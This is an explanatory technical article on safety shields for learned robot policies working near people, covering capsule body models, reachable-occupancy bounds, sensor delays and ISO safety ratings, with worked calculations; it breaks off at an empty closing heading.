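# Safety shields for learned robot policies working near people: protective stops, capsule models of the body and the cost in usefulness

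## What a safety shield does and why learned policies need one

A safety shield is a layer of software and sensors that monitors a robot at work and slows, stops or redirects it when it could hit a person. It sits between the program that computes the robot's motions and the motors that carry them out. Factories have long used simpler versions, such as a light curtain that halts a machine when somebody walks through the beam. Researchers are now working on a harder case, where the robot and the person share a table and the robot's motions come from a neural network instead of code an engineer wrote line by line. Every stop delays the work, so a shield that stops the robot whenever anyone comes close can make it safe but nearly useless.

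### Why good average behaviour is not enough

A learned policy is a controller that turns observations, such as camera images and joint angles, into robot motions, and that acquired this mapping from demonstrations or by trial and error. Many recent ones are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a verbal instruction and output motions. Most of these learn by imitation, as Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to minimise

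$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)\Big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action $a_t$, given the observations so far and the instruction $l$. The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the demonstrations. A policy can therefore reach a very low loss while behaving badly in a situation that is rare in the data, and a situation missing from the data does not enter the loss at all. A hand that darts under the gripper is probably missing, since people who record demonstrations have every reason to keep their hands clear.

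Reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error, has the same gap because it maximises expected reward. Suppose a finished task earns 1 point and striking a person loses 100. A policy that strikes someone once in 10,000 tasks loses 0.01 points per task on average. A policy that never strikes anyone but finishes two fewer tasks in every hundred loses 0.02, so maximising expected reward selects the policy that hits people. A bigger penalty changes how many finished tasks offset one strike, but it doesn't limit the harm. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) make the same point about penalties in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, noting that even an agent that has stopped exploring and only uses its best-known actions may pick an unsafe one.

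Vision-language-action models add a timing problem. Many of them output an action chunk, a short sequence of future motions computed from a single observation, so the robot may be carrying out motions planned before the person last moved. Li and colleagues also point out that errors compound, because one misread image can push the robot into an out-of-distribution state, a situation unlike its training data, where the next output is even less reliable.

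Training caution into the policy is the obvious alternative to a shield, and it helps, but it falls far short of a guarantee. *CarryOn* (2026) tested policies on LIBERO-Safety, a simulated benchmark in which an arm must complete its task without unsafe contact, and found violations in 52.6% of episodes even after fine-tuning on safe demonstrations. In *RHINO*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) taught a humanoid robot to back off when a person interfered, for instance by taking away the can it was reaching for. With interruptions in 1% of the training data, the robot never reacted properly. At 20%, the highest share they tried, it reacted properly in 85% of runs when picking up a can, 90% when stacking a plate and 60% when stamping a paper. These reactions are useful, but they aren't reliable enough to protect a person's fingers.

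### The loop

A shield leaves the policy as it is and checks what comes out of it. The cycle, which repeats many times a second, goes roughly like this:

1. Sense where the person is, with cameras, depth sensors or laser scanners.
2. Compute the gap between the person and the robot or, where the rules allow contact, how hard a contact could be.
3. Compare the result with a limit.
4. If the result is acceptable, pass the policy's command to the motors. If it isn't, slow the robot, stop it or substitute another motion.
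5. Keep measuring, and hand control back to the policy when the way is clear.

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) stresses that the shield in this arrangement acts before the unsafe motion happens and works regardless of how the controller learned. A developer can therefore add a shield after the controller has been trained. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), for example, runs one beside a pretrained vision-language-action model without changing its weights.

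Shield designs differ most in how they respond to risk. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) assigns each situation a risk level and specifies which of four actions are permitted at that level: continuing, slowing down, a protective stop or an emergency stop. Its monitor picks the least restrictive permitted action. Without this rule, a monitor could satisfy its safety policy by never letting the robot move, because a full stop is always permitted, even when nothing is wrong.

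The humanoid in *RHINO* has about the simplest shield that runs on a real robot. The machine is a Unitree H1, of which only the head, arms and hands take part, and it plays a waiter or an office assistant for a person sitting opposite. Learned policies produce its motions. Separately, a "safety supervisor" computes the positions of a few key points on the robot's arms from the joint angles, and takes the positions of the person's hands from a depth camera. If $h_i$ are the hand points, $r_j$ the arm points and $d$ the limit, the robot halts when

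$$\min_{i,j} \lVert h_i - r_j \rVert < d$$

and it holds its current pose until the distance is back in the safe range.

Most later refinements in the field add things that this short rule leaves out. The points have no thickness, so the real gap between skin and metal is smaller than the computed one. Enclosing limbs in capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) corrects this. The rule compares only hands, so a face leaning towards the arm doesn't trigger it. It also has no term for speed, although a fast arm needs more room to stop than a slow one. Because the robot freezes in place, only the person can restore the distance.

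Choosing $d$ is also awkward. Chen and colleagues single out handshakes and handing over plates as skills where the supervisor matters most, because the hand and the robot come so close. A large $d$ would make these same skills impossible.

Chen and colleagues report that the camera's position estimates drift over time and are lost when an object or the robot's own arm blocks the view, and that the supervisor then misjudges the situation. One standard remedy for a lost sensor is to stop the robot. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) requires a humanoid to make a protective stop if the camera disconnects and caps its speed at 30% when a person is within 1.0 m. But these rules are text in the prompt of the language model that directs the robot, so they hold only as long as the model follows them. A shield in the sense used here has to be a separate mechanism that still works when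 the policy fails to behave safely.

*CarryOn* includes a small test of the shield on a real arm. The policy had learned to move a carrot with nothing in the way, and the experimenters then put an obstacle in its path. The robot avoided contact in all 20 runs with the shield and in none of the 20 without it. Twenty clean runs are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14% (at 95% confidence), and results with an obstacle may not hold for a person. In simulated tests with a policy called OpenVLA-OFT, the same shield cut violations to 17.2% of episodes, compared with 42.0% for an earlier shield.

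### Where the idea comes from, and what the guarantee covers

The word "shield" comes from the mathematical study of software correctness. In 2015 Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed attaching a shield to a reactive system, a program that responds continuously to inputs, to enforce safety properties while it runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017, presented at the AAAI conference in 2018) extended the idea to learning agents. They wanted the shield to enforce a written safety specification both during and after training, and to forbid only actions that could endanger safety. Their shield can sit before the agent and give it a list of safe actions, or sit after the agent and replace any unsafe action it chooses. The second arrangement suits a pretrained robot policy because the policy needs no changes.

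To find safe actions, the method treats the world as an opponent in a game. It starts with the set of unsafe states, such as collisions, and adds every state from which the opponent can force the system into that set whatever the agent does. It repeats this until the set stops growing. The remaining states form the "winning region", and the shield allows an action only if the system is certain to stay inside it. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a cliff. Braking at the edge is too late, so being close and fast must already count as losing. The same is true of a robot arm moving towards a hand, and most of the engineering in robot shields goes into working out which distances and speeds count as losing.

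This procedure proves something about a model, and Könighofer and colleagues write that the guarantees "are always relative to the world model". A shield can ensure that the system never enters a state marked as a collision, but it can't ensure that a vision system recognised the object correctly. For a robot near people, the model has to include how far the body extends, how fast a person can move, how old the camera image is and how long the robot takes to stop. If somebody moves faster than the model assumes, the robot may hit them even though the proof is valid.

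A model could rule this out by treating the person as an adversary, but Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021) argue in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* that that approach is usually far too conservative, because the robot would have to keep a very large distance at all times. They assume instead that a person who can't otherwise be sure of safety will take some sensible backup action, such as braking. Before each step, their algorithm predicts where the controller's next action leads and checks whether the robot and the person could both come safely to rest from there using only backup actions. If they couldn't, the robot brakes instead of taking the action. They tested the algorithm in simulated driving, where drivers do tend to watch the road. The assumption looks weaker for someone at a workbench half turned away from the robot.

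A conservative shield, one that also intervenes where no harm would have followed, can reduce a robot's performance. Könighofer and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated delivery drone on a grid with buildings and occasional gusts of wind. They trained it under shields that tolerated a 0%, 3% or 5% risk of a crash within 20 steps. The zero-risk shield forced the drone onto a long detour and lowered its final reward. With a little risk allowed, the drone learned faster and got a higher reward than it did under the zero-risk shield or with no shield at all. The simulation is very simple, and the 3% figure should not be taken as an acceptable chance of hitting a person.

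### Stops, modes and standards

A shield halts a robot with a protective stop, which a safety function triggers automatically and after which work can resume. An emergency stop is triggered by a person, who presses the red button when something has gone wrong. Microsoft's robot safety rules require every robot system to have both, with the emergency stop independent so that it still works if the shield crashes or makes a mistake. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), the international standard for industrial robots, also treats them as separate functions, alongside the normal stop. Research papers use the terms more loosely. For example, the monitor in *LeanSafeHRC* automatically selects an "emergency stop" at the highest risk level.

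Industrial robotics also has a standard list of ways for a person and a robot to share a space. ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), sets out four. In a monitored stop, the robot stands still while the person is in the shared space, and a safety function checks that it does. In hand guiding, the person steers the robot with a hand-operated device. Speed and separation monitoring lets the robot keep moving as long as it can stop before the person reaches it. Power and force limiting allows contact as long as its force, pressure or energy stays below set limits. Shields for learned policies mostly build on the last two, because these let the policy keep working with someone nearby. The supervisor in *RHINO* is a crude form of separation monitoring that uses a fixed limit instead of a calculated stopping distance.

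The standards behind these modes overlap. ISO 10218 is the main one for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), covers the complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the surrounding cell. ISO/TS 15066 began as a supplement on collaboration, and the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 absorbed most of it into Part 2. The clause on collaborative applications there lists hand guiding, separation monitoring and force limiting, while monitored standstill has moved to the general safety functions. The revision also added cybersecurity requirements, sorted robots into two classes for functional safety, and dropped the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be verified as collaborative. ISO/TS 15066 is still in print, but ISO has listed it as "to be revised" since June 2025. ISO's *Safety of machinery*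 (2024), or ISO 13855, is a general standard on how far a safeguard must be from a hazard, and ISO 10218 takes precedence where the two differ. The distance formula in ISO 13855 uses fixed approach speeds, which *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives as 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand. The formula does not account for running, jumping or falling. ISO excludes service robots, consumer products and places open to the public from Part 2 of ISO 10218, so it does not cover a humanoid clearing plates in somebody's kitchen.

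## Modelling the body and the robot as capsules

A shield with a guarantee has to cover the whole limb, including the parts between the few points that *RHINO*'s supervisor compares. Researchers often use capsules for this. A handful of capsules cover a person's upper body, and a computer can calculate the distance between two capsules within microseconds.

### A segment and a radius

Pereira, Baumann and colleagues, in *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, define the capsule with end points $p_a$ and $p_b$ and radius $r$ as

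$$C = \overline{p_a p_b} \oplus B(0; r)$$

where $\overline{p_a p_b}$ is the line segment between the end points and $B(0; r)$ is a ball of radius $r$ around the origin. The symbol $\oplus$ is the Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one set to every point of the other. Adding a ball to a segment puts a copy of the ball around every point of the segment, so the capsule consists of all points within a distance $r$ of it. If the two end points coincide, the capsule is just a ball.

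This definition makes the gap between two capsules easy to find. Let $d$ be the shortest distance between their segments, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ their radii. Every point of capsule A lies within $r_A$ of its segment, and every point of capsule B within $r_B$ of its own, so while the capsules are apart no two of these points can be closer than $d - r_A - r_B$. Two points do come that close. To find them, start at the nearest points of the two segments and move from each towards the other, by $r_A$ on one side and $r_B$ on the other. Therefore

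$$\text{gap} = d - r_A - r_B$$

and a negative result means that the capsules overlap.

That leaves the distance between two segments. A point on the first is $p(s) = p_1 + s(p_2 - p_1)$ with $s$ between 0 and 1, and a point on the second is $q(t)$, written the same way. The squared distance between them is a quadratic function of $s$ and $t$, so setting its derivatives to zero gives two linear equations in two unknowns. If a solution falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the nearest point is an end of the segment, and the program uses that end. This takes a few dozen multiplications, and the number hardly varies between pairs. Pereira and colleagues chose capsules partly because checks between polyhedra (solids with flat faces) are slower and take a less predictable time. Their robot received a new command every 2 milliseconds, so a safety check that sometimes finished late would be of little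 use.

Some shields still work with points. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) computes the distance from each key point on the person to each chosen point on the robot. How well this works depends on how densely the points cover the limbs. Suppose a human forearm and a robot link, both 0.40 m long, cross at right angles at their midpoints, with their centre-lines 0.15 m apart. If the points are only at the ends, the nearest pair is 0.32 m apart. But if the forearm and link have radii of 0.08 m and 0.06 m, their surfaces are only 0.01 m apart.

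It is also easy to omit the radius from the formulas. *Digital-Twin Evaluation for Proactive Human-Robot Collision Avoidance via Prediction-Guided A-RRT* (2025) models limbs as capsules and computes a collision risk from $d$, which it defines as the distance to the capsule's axis. The highest penalty applies when $d < 0$. A distance to a line can't be negative, so this case can only arise if the program subtracts the radius first.

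### Spheres, boxes and meshes

A single sphere is even simpler than a capsule, but it fits a long limb badly. For a forearm 25 cm long from elbow to wrist, with a radius of 5 cm, a capsule has a volume of about 2.5 litres. The smallest sphere that contains this capsule has a radius of 17.5 cm and a volume of about 22 litres, so the robot would have to avoid nine times as much space. A row of small spheres follows the limb more closely but adds many more pairs to check. A mesh, a surface made of thousands of small triangles, fits best but has the most pairs. Much of its precision is also wasted on a moving person, because the sensors measure the person's position only to within some millimetres or centimetres.

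Cai, Abanes and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Human-to-Humanoid Motion Imitation Using Control Barrier Functions*, compared several of these shapes in a simulation of a humanoid robot that copies a person's movements. Their shield is a filter that corrects the robot's joint speeds, with one constraint for each pair of shapes. A coarse set of spheres required 705 constraints and a finer set 1,988, compared with 72 for either capsules or boxes. On a graphics processor, capsules were the fastest option, slightly ahead of the coarse spheres and about eight times as fast as boxes. On an ordinary processor they were the slowest, taking more than twice as long as any other option. The routines also had to supply derivatives, which the filter needs but a plain overlap check does not. Capsules therefore keep the number of checks small, but whether that saves time depends on the software and hardware.

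### Covering a person

Pereira and colleagues cover the upper body with seven shapes: a ball around each hand, a capsule around each forearm and each upper arm, and one large capsule around the torso and head together. They do not model the legs. Six infrared cameras locate the body by tracking reflective markers on the hands, elbows, shoulders and neck.

Cai and colleagues also use seven shapes, all of them capsules, for the torso, upper arms, forearms and thighs. They locate the person's joints with a single camera and model the robot with the same seven parts. The head and hands have no capsules of their own, so the filter protects the face only if the torso capsule extends past the neck, and the fingers only if the forearm capsules extend past the wrists.

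The most complete model is in SaRA, an open-source program from the Technical University of Munich. *SaRA*, by Schepp, Thumm and colleagues, divides the body into 14 parts: the head, the torso, and an upper arm, forearm, hand, thigh, shin and foot on each side. Balls enclose the head, hands and feet, and capsules enclose the rest. The radii are 0.3 m for the head and the torso, 0.1 m for the arms and 0.205 m for the hands.

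The figure for the hands comes from *Overapproximative Human Arm Occupancy Prediction for Collision Avoidance* (Pereira and Althoff, 2017), which took it from published body measurements. It is the distance from the wrist to the tip of the middle finger in a British man at the 95th percentile, meaning that 95% of British men have shorter hands. A ball of this radius around the wrist contains the hand however the wrist and fingers bend, so the shield doesn't have to track fingers. The 0.1 m for the arms is more than the radius of a real arm and leaves room for clothing. Pereira and Althoff's 2016 paper, *Overapproximative Arm Occupancy Prediction for Human-Robot Co-existence Built from Archetypal Movements*, allowed 0.08 m for the same purpose.

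Measurement error also increases the capsule's radius. If the sensor can misplace a joint by up to 4 mm, as Schepp and colleagues assumed for their motion-capture system, the true position is within 4 mm of the reading, so the radius grows by 4 mm. Errors in limb length are harder to handle in models that work from joint angles, because a wrong length for the upper arm shifts the whole forearm. Pereira and Althoff solved this by giving the upper arm an imaginary sliding joint whose range of travel equals the possible error.

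These sizes don't cover every case. One British man in twenty has a longer hand than the ball allows for, so his fingertips may stick out when he stretches his fingers. A closed fist leaves some room inside the ball, so a short tool may fit, but a long screwdriver or a sheet of metal won't. The capsule around the gripper must likewise include whatever the gripper is holding, and a learned policy may pick up objects that nobody measured in advance. An allowance of a few centimetres for sleeves doesn't cover a scarf or an open coat. Schepp and colleagues left the legs out of their tests because their robot couldn't reach them, which is sensible for that setup but not for a humanoid or an arm on a moving base.

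Larger radii would close most of these gaps, but the robot would then have to keep away from more empty space. Kong, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Geometric Retargeting Solver for Upper Body Humanoid Robot Teleoperation*, describe this trade-off for a filter meant to stop a robot's arms from hitting each other. They had the robot copy a person rolling their fists around each other in front of the chest. The filter, which ran about 250 times a second, reduced the share of poses in which the robot's parts collided from nearly half to about 1.3%, but the robot's arms followed the person's less exactly. Kong and colleagues note that capsule size sets the balance between safety and accuracy, and leave the best setting to future work.

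### How a body capsule grows

A capsule around the arm's present position isn't enough, because the arm can move while the robot is stopping. If no part of the body moves faster than $v_{\max}$, then after a time $t$ every point of the arm is within $v_{\max} t$ of where it started. The space the arm could have reached is therefore a capsule around the same segment, with the larger radius

$$r(t) = r + \delta + v_{\max}\, t$$

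where $\delta$ is the measurement error. This works for a limb that swings as well as for one that moves straight ahead. If both ends move by at most $v_{\max} t$, so does every point between them. The capsule for a later moment contains the capsules for all earlier ones, so the shield only has to check the last moment.

The time $t$, or horizon, runs from the measurement until the robot is at rest. Pereira and colleagues assume that the body moves at up to 2.0 m/s. Their robot took up to 174 ms to stop, and they added 12 ms for delays in sensing and control. Over the resulting 186 ms, each body capsule grows by 0.372 m.

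Schepp and colleagues recalculate the braking time from the robot's current motion. In their tests it averaged 0.187 s, with a maximum of 0.528 s. With a delay of 10 ms and the same top speed, the capsules around the person grow by 0.39 m for the average braking time and 1.08 m for the longest. A shield that always assumed the longest braking time would therefore forbid more than a metre of space around a person even when the robot was hardly moving. When the robot stands still, only the delay counts, and the capsules grow by 2 cm.

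Cai and colleagues keep their capsules a fixed size. Their filter treats the person as stationary during each control step and relies on a constant safety margin. This makes little difference over a few milliseconds, but such a filter doesn't check whether the robot could still stop in time if the person suddenly lunged forward.

A limit on acceleration can make the volumes smaller, because a resting hand can't reach 2 m/s in an instant. If the sensors also supply the velocity $\dot y$ of a point at position $y$, then after a time $t$ the point lies in a ball around $y + \dot y\, t$ with radius

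$$\delta_y + \delta_{\dot y}\, t + \tfrac{1}{2} a_{\max} t^2$$

where $\delta_y$ and $\delta_{\dot y}$ are the errors in position and velocity. SaRA uses an $a_{\max}$ of 50 m/s² for arms and hands. For a hand at rest, leaving the errors aside, this gives a radius of 1 cm after 20 ms, while the speed limit alone gives 4 cm. The advantage doesn't last, since the square of the time soon takes over. After 80 ms both limits give 16 cm, and at 186 ms the acceleration limit allows 0.86 m compared with 0.37 m for the speed limit. So with these values acceleration limits mostly help robots that stop in less than a tenth of a second. For the torso, with an $a_{\max}$ of 20 m/s², they help up to about 0.2 s.

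Arm length also limits where the hand can be. However fast the hand moves, it stays within an arm's length of the shoulder, so a ball of that radius around the shoulder contains the whole arm. The ball only has to grow by the distance the shoulder could move.

A person who obeys all three limits is inside all three volumes at once. A planned motion is therefore safe as soon as the robot's capsules avoid any one of them. Pereira and Althoff, in *A Cartesian-Space Method for Calculating Human Reachable Occupancy*, compared the average size of the volumes for an arm, in cubic metres:

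| Time after the measurement | Acceleration limit | Speed limit | Arm-length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–17 ms | 0.08 | 0.44 | 2.05 |
| 25–33 ms | 0.22 | 1.51 | 2.39 |
| 42–50 ms | 0.67 | 3.87 | 2.76 |
| 58–67 ms | 2.23 | 7.98 | 3.17 |

These volumes grow much faster than SaRA's because the limits came from people who punched and swung their arms as fast as they could. Within 50 ms, the length of the arm becomes a tighter limit than its speed.

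### Enclosing a moving robot link

The robot's side is easier to predict. As *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) points out, the controller knows the planned motion and follows it with only a small error, so the volumes around the robot can be tight. Pereira and colleagues enclose everything that one link passes through during a planned motion, including the braking at the end, in a single capsule:

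1. Start with a capsule around the link at rest, with radius $r$.
2. Follow each of its end points from the start of the motion to the stop. The path is usually curved, but it strays from a straight line by at most $\alpha (\Delta s)^2 / 8$. Here $\Delta s$ is the stretch of the planned path that the robot covers, measured in planned time, and $\alpha$ is the largest acceleration of the point along that stretch at the planned speed. Add this amount to $r$.
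3. For each end point, draw a ball of the new radius around its first and its last position, and find the smallest ball that contains both.
4. Find the smallest capsule that contains the two balls from step 3.

For example, suppose a link with a radius of 0.045 m covers 0.1 s of its planned path before it comes to rest. If $\alpha$ is 4 m/s², the curve adds $4 \times 0.1^2 / 8 = 0.005$ m. If each end point travels 0.02 m, the radius of the ball in step 3 increases by half that distance, 0.01 m. The capsule around the whole motion then has a radius of 0.06 m.

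A longer motion requires a fatter capsule, which encloses more space that the link never enters. Splitting the motion into shorter pieces, each with its own capsule, reduces this extra space. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of joints.

Kong and colleagues instead check a series of poses between the start and the goal. Without these checks, one arm could pass through the other undetected between two collision-free poses. They space the poses according to the radius of the capsules, which makes a missed collision unlikely. A swept capsule rules out a missed collision because it includes every point in between. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) also uses capsules to enclose the space a link may occupy over an interval, and it adds a bound on the speed of every point in the capsule, which matters for shields that allow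 slow contact.

### From volumes to a decision

Suppose the 0.06 m capsule from the example covers the robot's motion until it is at rest, and the person's forearm has a radius of 0.08 m. The top speed is 2.0 m/s and the horizon 0.186 s. The two volumes stay apart if the distance between their centre-lines is more than

$$0.06 + 0.08 + 2.0 \times 0.186 = 0.512 \text{ m}$$

When the centre-lines are 0.60 m apart, the volumes are 0.088 m apart and the robot may proceed. At 0.50 m the volumes overlap by 0.012 m, and the robot must stop with a braking motion it has already checked. The forearm's original capsule is then still 0.36 m from the robot's.

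Other body parts need more room. With SaRA's radii, the limit is 0.637 m from the wrist and 0.732 m from the centre of the head.

Nearly three quarters of the 0.512 m allows for the arm possibly moving, so a more exact model of the arm would gain little. Reducing the arm's modelled radius by 2 cm lets the robot work 2 cm closer, while stopping 50 ms sooner lets it work 10 cm closer.

### Tests on recorded movements

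The calculation depends on the limits for human speed and acceleration. To find them, Pereira and Althoff recorded 38 people (12 women and 26 men, aged 18 to 49) punching and swinging their arms as fast as possible. They then tested the resulting volumes on public recordings from Carnegie Mellon University. In the 2016 version, they predicted the space an arm could occupy 17, 25 and 33 ms ahead and checked whether all the markers on the arm stayed inside. For comparison, they tested arm capsules that grew at 1.6 m/s, a speed they took from the 2010 edition of ISO 13855.

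| Type of movement | Contained with the measured limits | Contained at a fixed 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday, including stumbling | 96 of 96 | 93 of 96 |
| Sport | 67 of 67 | 44 of 67 |
| Dance | 58 of 58 | 19 of 58 |
| Acrobatics | 60 of 68 | 17 of 68 |

The fixed speed thus failed on some everyday movements, even though the test was lenient. The elbow marker sits at the centre of a capsule with a radius of 8 cm, so it has to travel 8 cm further than the model allows before it counts as outside the capsule. Over 33 ms, the elbow could therefore exceed the assumed speed by up to 2.4 m/s without being counted as outside. Over the 186 ms that a real robot may need, that margin falls to 0.43 m/s. Few arm movements stay at top speed for that long, but the short tests can't be used to tell how often a longer prediction would fail. Pereira and Althoff also did not test the 2.0 m/s that Pereira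 and colleagues and SaRA assume.

The measured limits are much more reliable, but they make the volumes much larger. At 33 ms the average volume was 0.54 m³, compared with 0.09 m³ for the fixed speed. At 50 ms it was around 1.5 m³, close to the total of about 1.6 m³ that Pereira and Althoff estimate an arm can reach. For a robot that takes 186 ms to stop, the volume would have to include everywhere the hand can reach. This makes a fixed speed attractive in practice, although the guarantee then doesn't cover somebody who moves faster. Pereira and colleagues chose the simple 2.0 m/s model to compare their method fairly with an ordinary stop zone.

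In the 2017 version, Pereira and Althoff made the volumes smaller by linking acceleration to the arm's current position and speed. An elbow at the end of its range can only accelerate back the other way. The new volumes still contained all the everyday movements, but a few of the other movements went outside them. When they halved the measured limits, some everyday movements did too, which suggests that the measured limits aren't much larger than necessary. Pereira and Althoff argue that a factory shield can ignore acrobatics because workplace rules usually forbid them, and that legislators and standards committees should decide which movements count. The argument is weaker in a home, where children run and jump. These arm models also leave out movements of the spine and shoulder girdle, which Pereira and Althoff say future versions should include.

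The test of the three separate limits exposed a weakness in combining them. All three contained the arm in all 90 recordings of movements like those at a workstation. In sport, the speed and arm-length limits never failed, but the acceleration limit failed in 1 of 32 basketball recordings and in 4 of 13 recordings of other sports. A shield that approves a motion as soon as one volume is clear is only safe if all three volumes are correct. It would rely on the acceleration limit whenever that limit gives the smallest volume, and the other two limits would not correct an error in it.

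### How fast SaRA runs

The early arm models took about 200 microseconds to make a prediction for an arm with one of the simple limits, and 460 with a model of the joints. SaRA is much faster. Schepp and colleagues timed it on a laptop processor while a person wearing markers approached a moving robot arm, punched at its gripper, tried to headbutt it, and put down a box beside it. The headbutt had the highest average times. Computing the volumes for all three limits and checking them against the robot took 22 microseconds on average and 98 at most. Robot controllers typically send a command every 500 to 4,000 microseconds, so even at the slowest time SaRA could process five people within the shortest cycle. However, these runs covered only the upper body, and the longest time in a few experiments is not a proven upper limit.

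SaRA detected every potential collision in these experiments, and the robot stopped in time. The program accepts joint positions from any source, and earlier versions of the method ran with light curtains and depth cameras as well as motion capture. The project's home page, TUM's *SaRA*, also lists a check of the volumes against point clouds, the raw 3D points from a depth sensor. A developer could use this check to look for objects that the body model leaves out, such as a tool in the person's hand.

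## Sensing the person: error, delay and missed detections

The capsule calculations take the positions of the person's wrists, elbows and shoulders as given. The guarantee holds only if the sensors supply a position for every body part the robot could hit, with a maximum error and delay. An average error isn't enough, because the robot could hit the person when the error is larger than average. The sensors must also detect everyone present, since a person they miss gets no capsules.

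The maximum error $\delta$ and the maximum delay $T$ both enlarge the capsules. At 2.0 m/s, each millisecond of delay adds 2 mm, so a sensor with an error of 4 mm and a delay of 10 ms adds 24 mm, less than the 30 mm added by a perfectly accurate sensor with a delay of 15 ms.

### A delay budget

Pereira and colleagues allowed 12 ms for sensing and control. The table breaks this down and repeats the calculation for an ordinary camera that takes 30 images a second, first with the same fast software and then with a neural network that finds people in the image.

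| Source of delay | Motion capture, 250 images/s | Camera, 30 images/s | Camera with neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next image | 4 ms | 33 ms | 33 ms |
| Software that locates the person | 5 ms | 5 ms | 58 ms |
| Transmission | 1 ms | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| Control cycle | 2 ms | 2 ms | 2 ms |
| Total | 12 ms | 41 ms | 94 ms |
| Distance at 2.0 m/s | 2.4 cm | 8.3 cm | 18.8 cm |

The delay includes the full wait between images because a person may start to move just after the camera has taken one. The manufacturer stated a software delay of 2.8 ms for ten tracked objects. Pereira and colleagues tracked seven and conservatively allowed 5 ms.

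The 58 ms comes from *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which timed 10,000 cycles of a person detector on small, cheap computers. The time from capturing an image to the decision averaged 35 to 40 ms, depending on the scene, and was 58 ms at worst. A shield has to allow for the worst case. Allowing only for the 35 ms average would shorten the separation distance by almost 5 cm, but the shield would react too late whenever the computer ran slowly.

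Pereira and colleagues' robot needs 174 ms to brake. Including that time, the capsules grow by 0.37 m with motion capture and 0.54 m with the camera and neural network. If the detector may miss the person in one image before the robot reacts, the delay increases by 33 ms and the capsules grow by nearly 7 cm more.

### What each sensor sees

Motion capture gives accurate positions, but only for reflective markers attached to the person. A depth camera needs no markers. It measures the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel, and a neural network called a pose estimator locates the person's joints in the image. Combining the two gives each joint's position in space. When the robot's arm blocks the camera's view of the person's wrist, the camera measures the distance to the arm instead. The pose estimator may still output a wrist position, but it is a guess, and the estimator's training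 does not limit how wrong that guess can be.

Factories mostly use simpler sensors. A laser scanner sweeps a beam in a flat plane and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits. The data sheet for one compact model, SICK's *NANS3-AAAZ30AN1* (2026), lists a scanning angle of 275°, a protective field of up to 3 m, a response time of 70 ms and a required supplement of 65 mm to the protective field. At 2.0 m/s, the delay and the supplement together add about 20 cm, slightly more than the figure for the camera with the neural network, which excludes the camera's position error. If the plane is at shin height, the scanner detects the legs of someone at a workbench but misses a hand reaching across it.

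A light curtain is a row of parallel beams between two posts. SICK lists a 12 ms response time for one model, which is as fast as the whole motion-capture chain. The curtain only detects that something at least 30 mm wide has interrupted a beam. It can't track where the person goes next, so the robot usually has to stop until the area is clear.

| Sensor | What it reports | Delay | Safety rating |
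|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture (Pereira and colleagues) | Positions of markers on the body | 9 ms | None |
| Camera with neural network (Huang and colleagues) | People in the image, mapped to zones | Up to 58 ms, plus the wait for an image | Aims at level d, no certificate |
| Laser scanner (SICK) | Distance to objects in one plane | 70 ms | Level d |
| Light curtain (SICK) | Whether something has crossed a line | 12 ms | Level e |

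So the sensors with a safety rating can't locate a hand, and the ones that can locate a hand have no rating.

### What a safety rating covers

The letters in the table are performance levels from ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* lists five levels, from a (the lowest) to e (the highest), each corresponding to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if the machine would not stop when it should. Level d allows between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ per hour, which is at worst one failure in a million hours, or 114 years of continuous running. Level e is ten times stricter. The revised standard calls this figure an average frequency instead of a probability, but DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's public accident insurers, says nothing technical has changed.

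A designer picks the level based on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm, using a chart reproduced on the product safety website Certifico. A robot that could seriously injure someone who works beside it all day needs level d if the person could usually avoid the harm, and level e if not.

A device's performance level depends on its failure rate, how it is built and how well it detects its own faults. SICK states $8.0 \times 10^{-8}$ dangerous failures per hour for the laser scanner, which is within the range for level e, but rates the device at level d. For the light curtain family, SICK (2025) states $1.53 \times 10^{-8}$ dangerous failures per hour and level e.

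These figures describe a device that breaks, but a neural network can overlook a crouching person in a grey coat while its hardware and program work exactly as built. Makers of laser scanners can address missed detections by stating the conditions under which the scanner works. SICK's scanner is for indoor use and detects surfaces that return at least 1.8% of the light, which an engineer can compare with the darkest clothing in the workshop. Neural networks have no similar list of conditions, because nobody knows which combinations of posture, clothing and lighting make them miss a person.

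Huang and colleagues' system uses two computers that process the images independently and monitor each other. If one crashes or loses power, the other keeps working while the first restarts, which takes about 40 seconds. But if both run the same network, they will tend to miss the same person. Huang and colleagues tested the person detection for speed, not for how often it missed somebody, and they don't claim certification. Their system also takes 2 seconds to report a faulty sensor, a delay they chose so that brief glitches wouldn't trigger an alarm. A person moving at 2.0 m/s covers 4 m in that time, so the second computer needs a working view of the same area.

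### Missed people and false alarms

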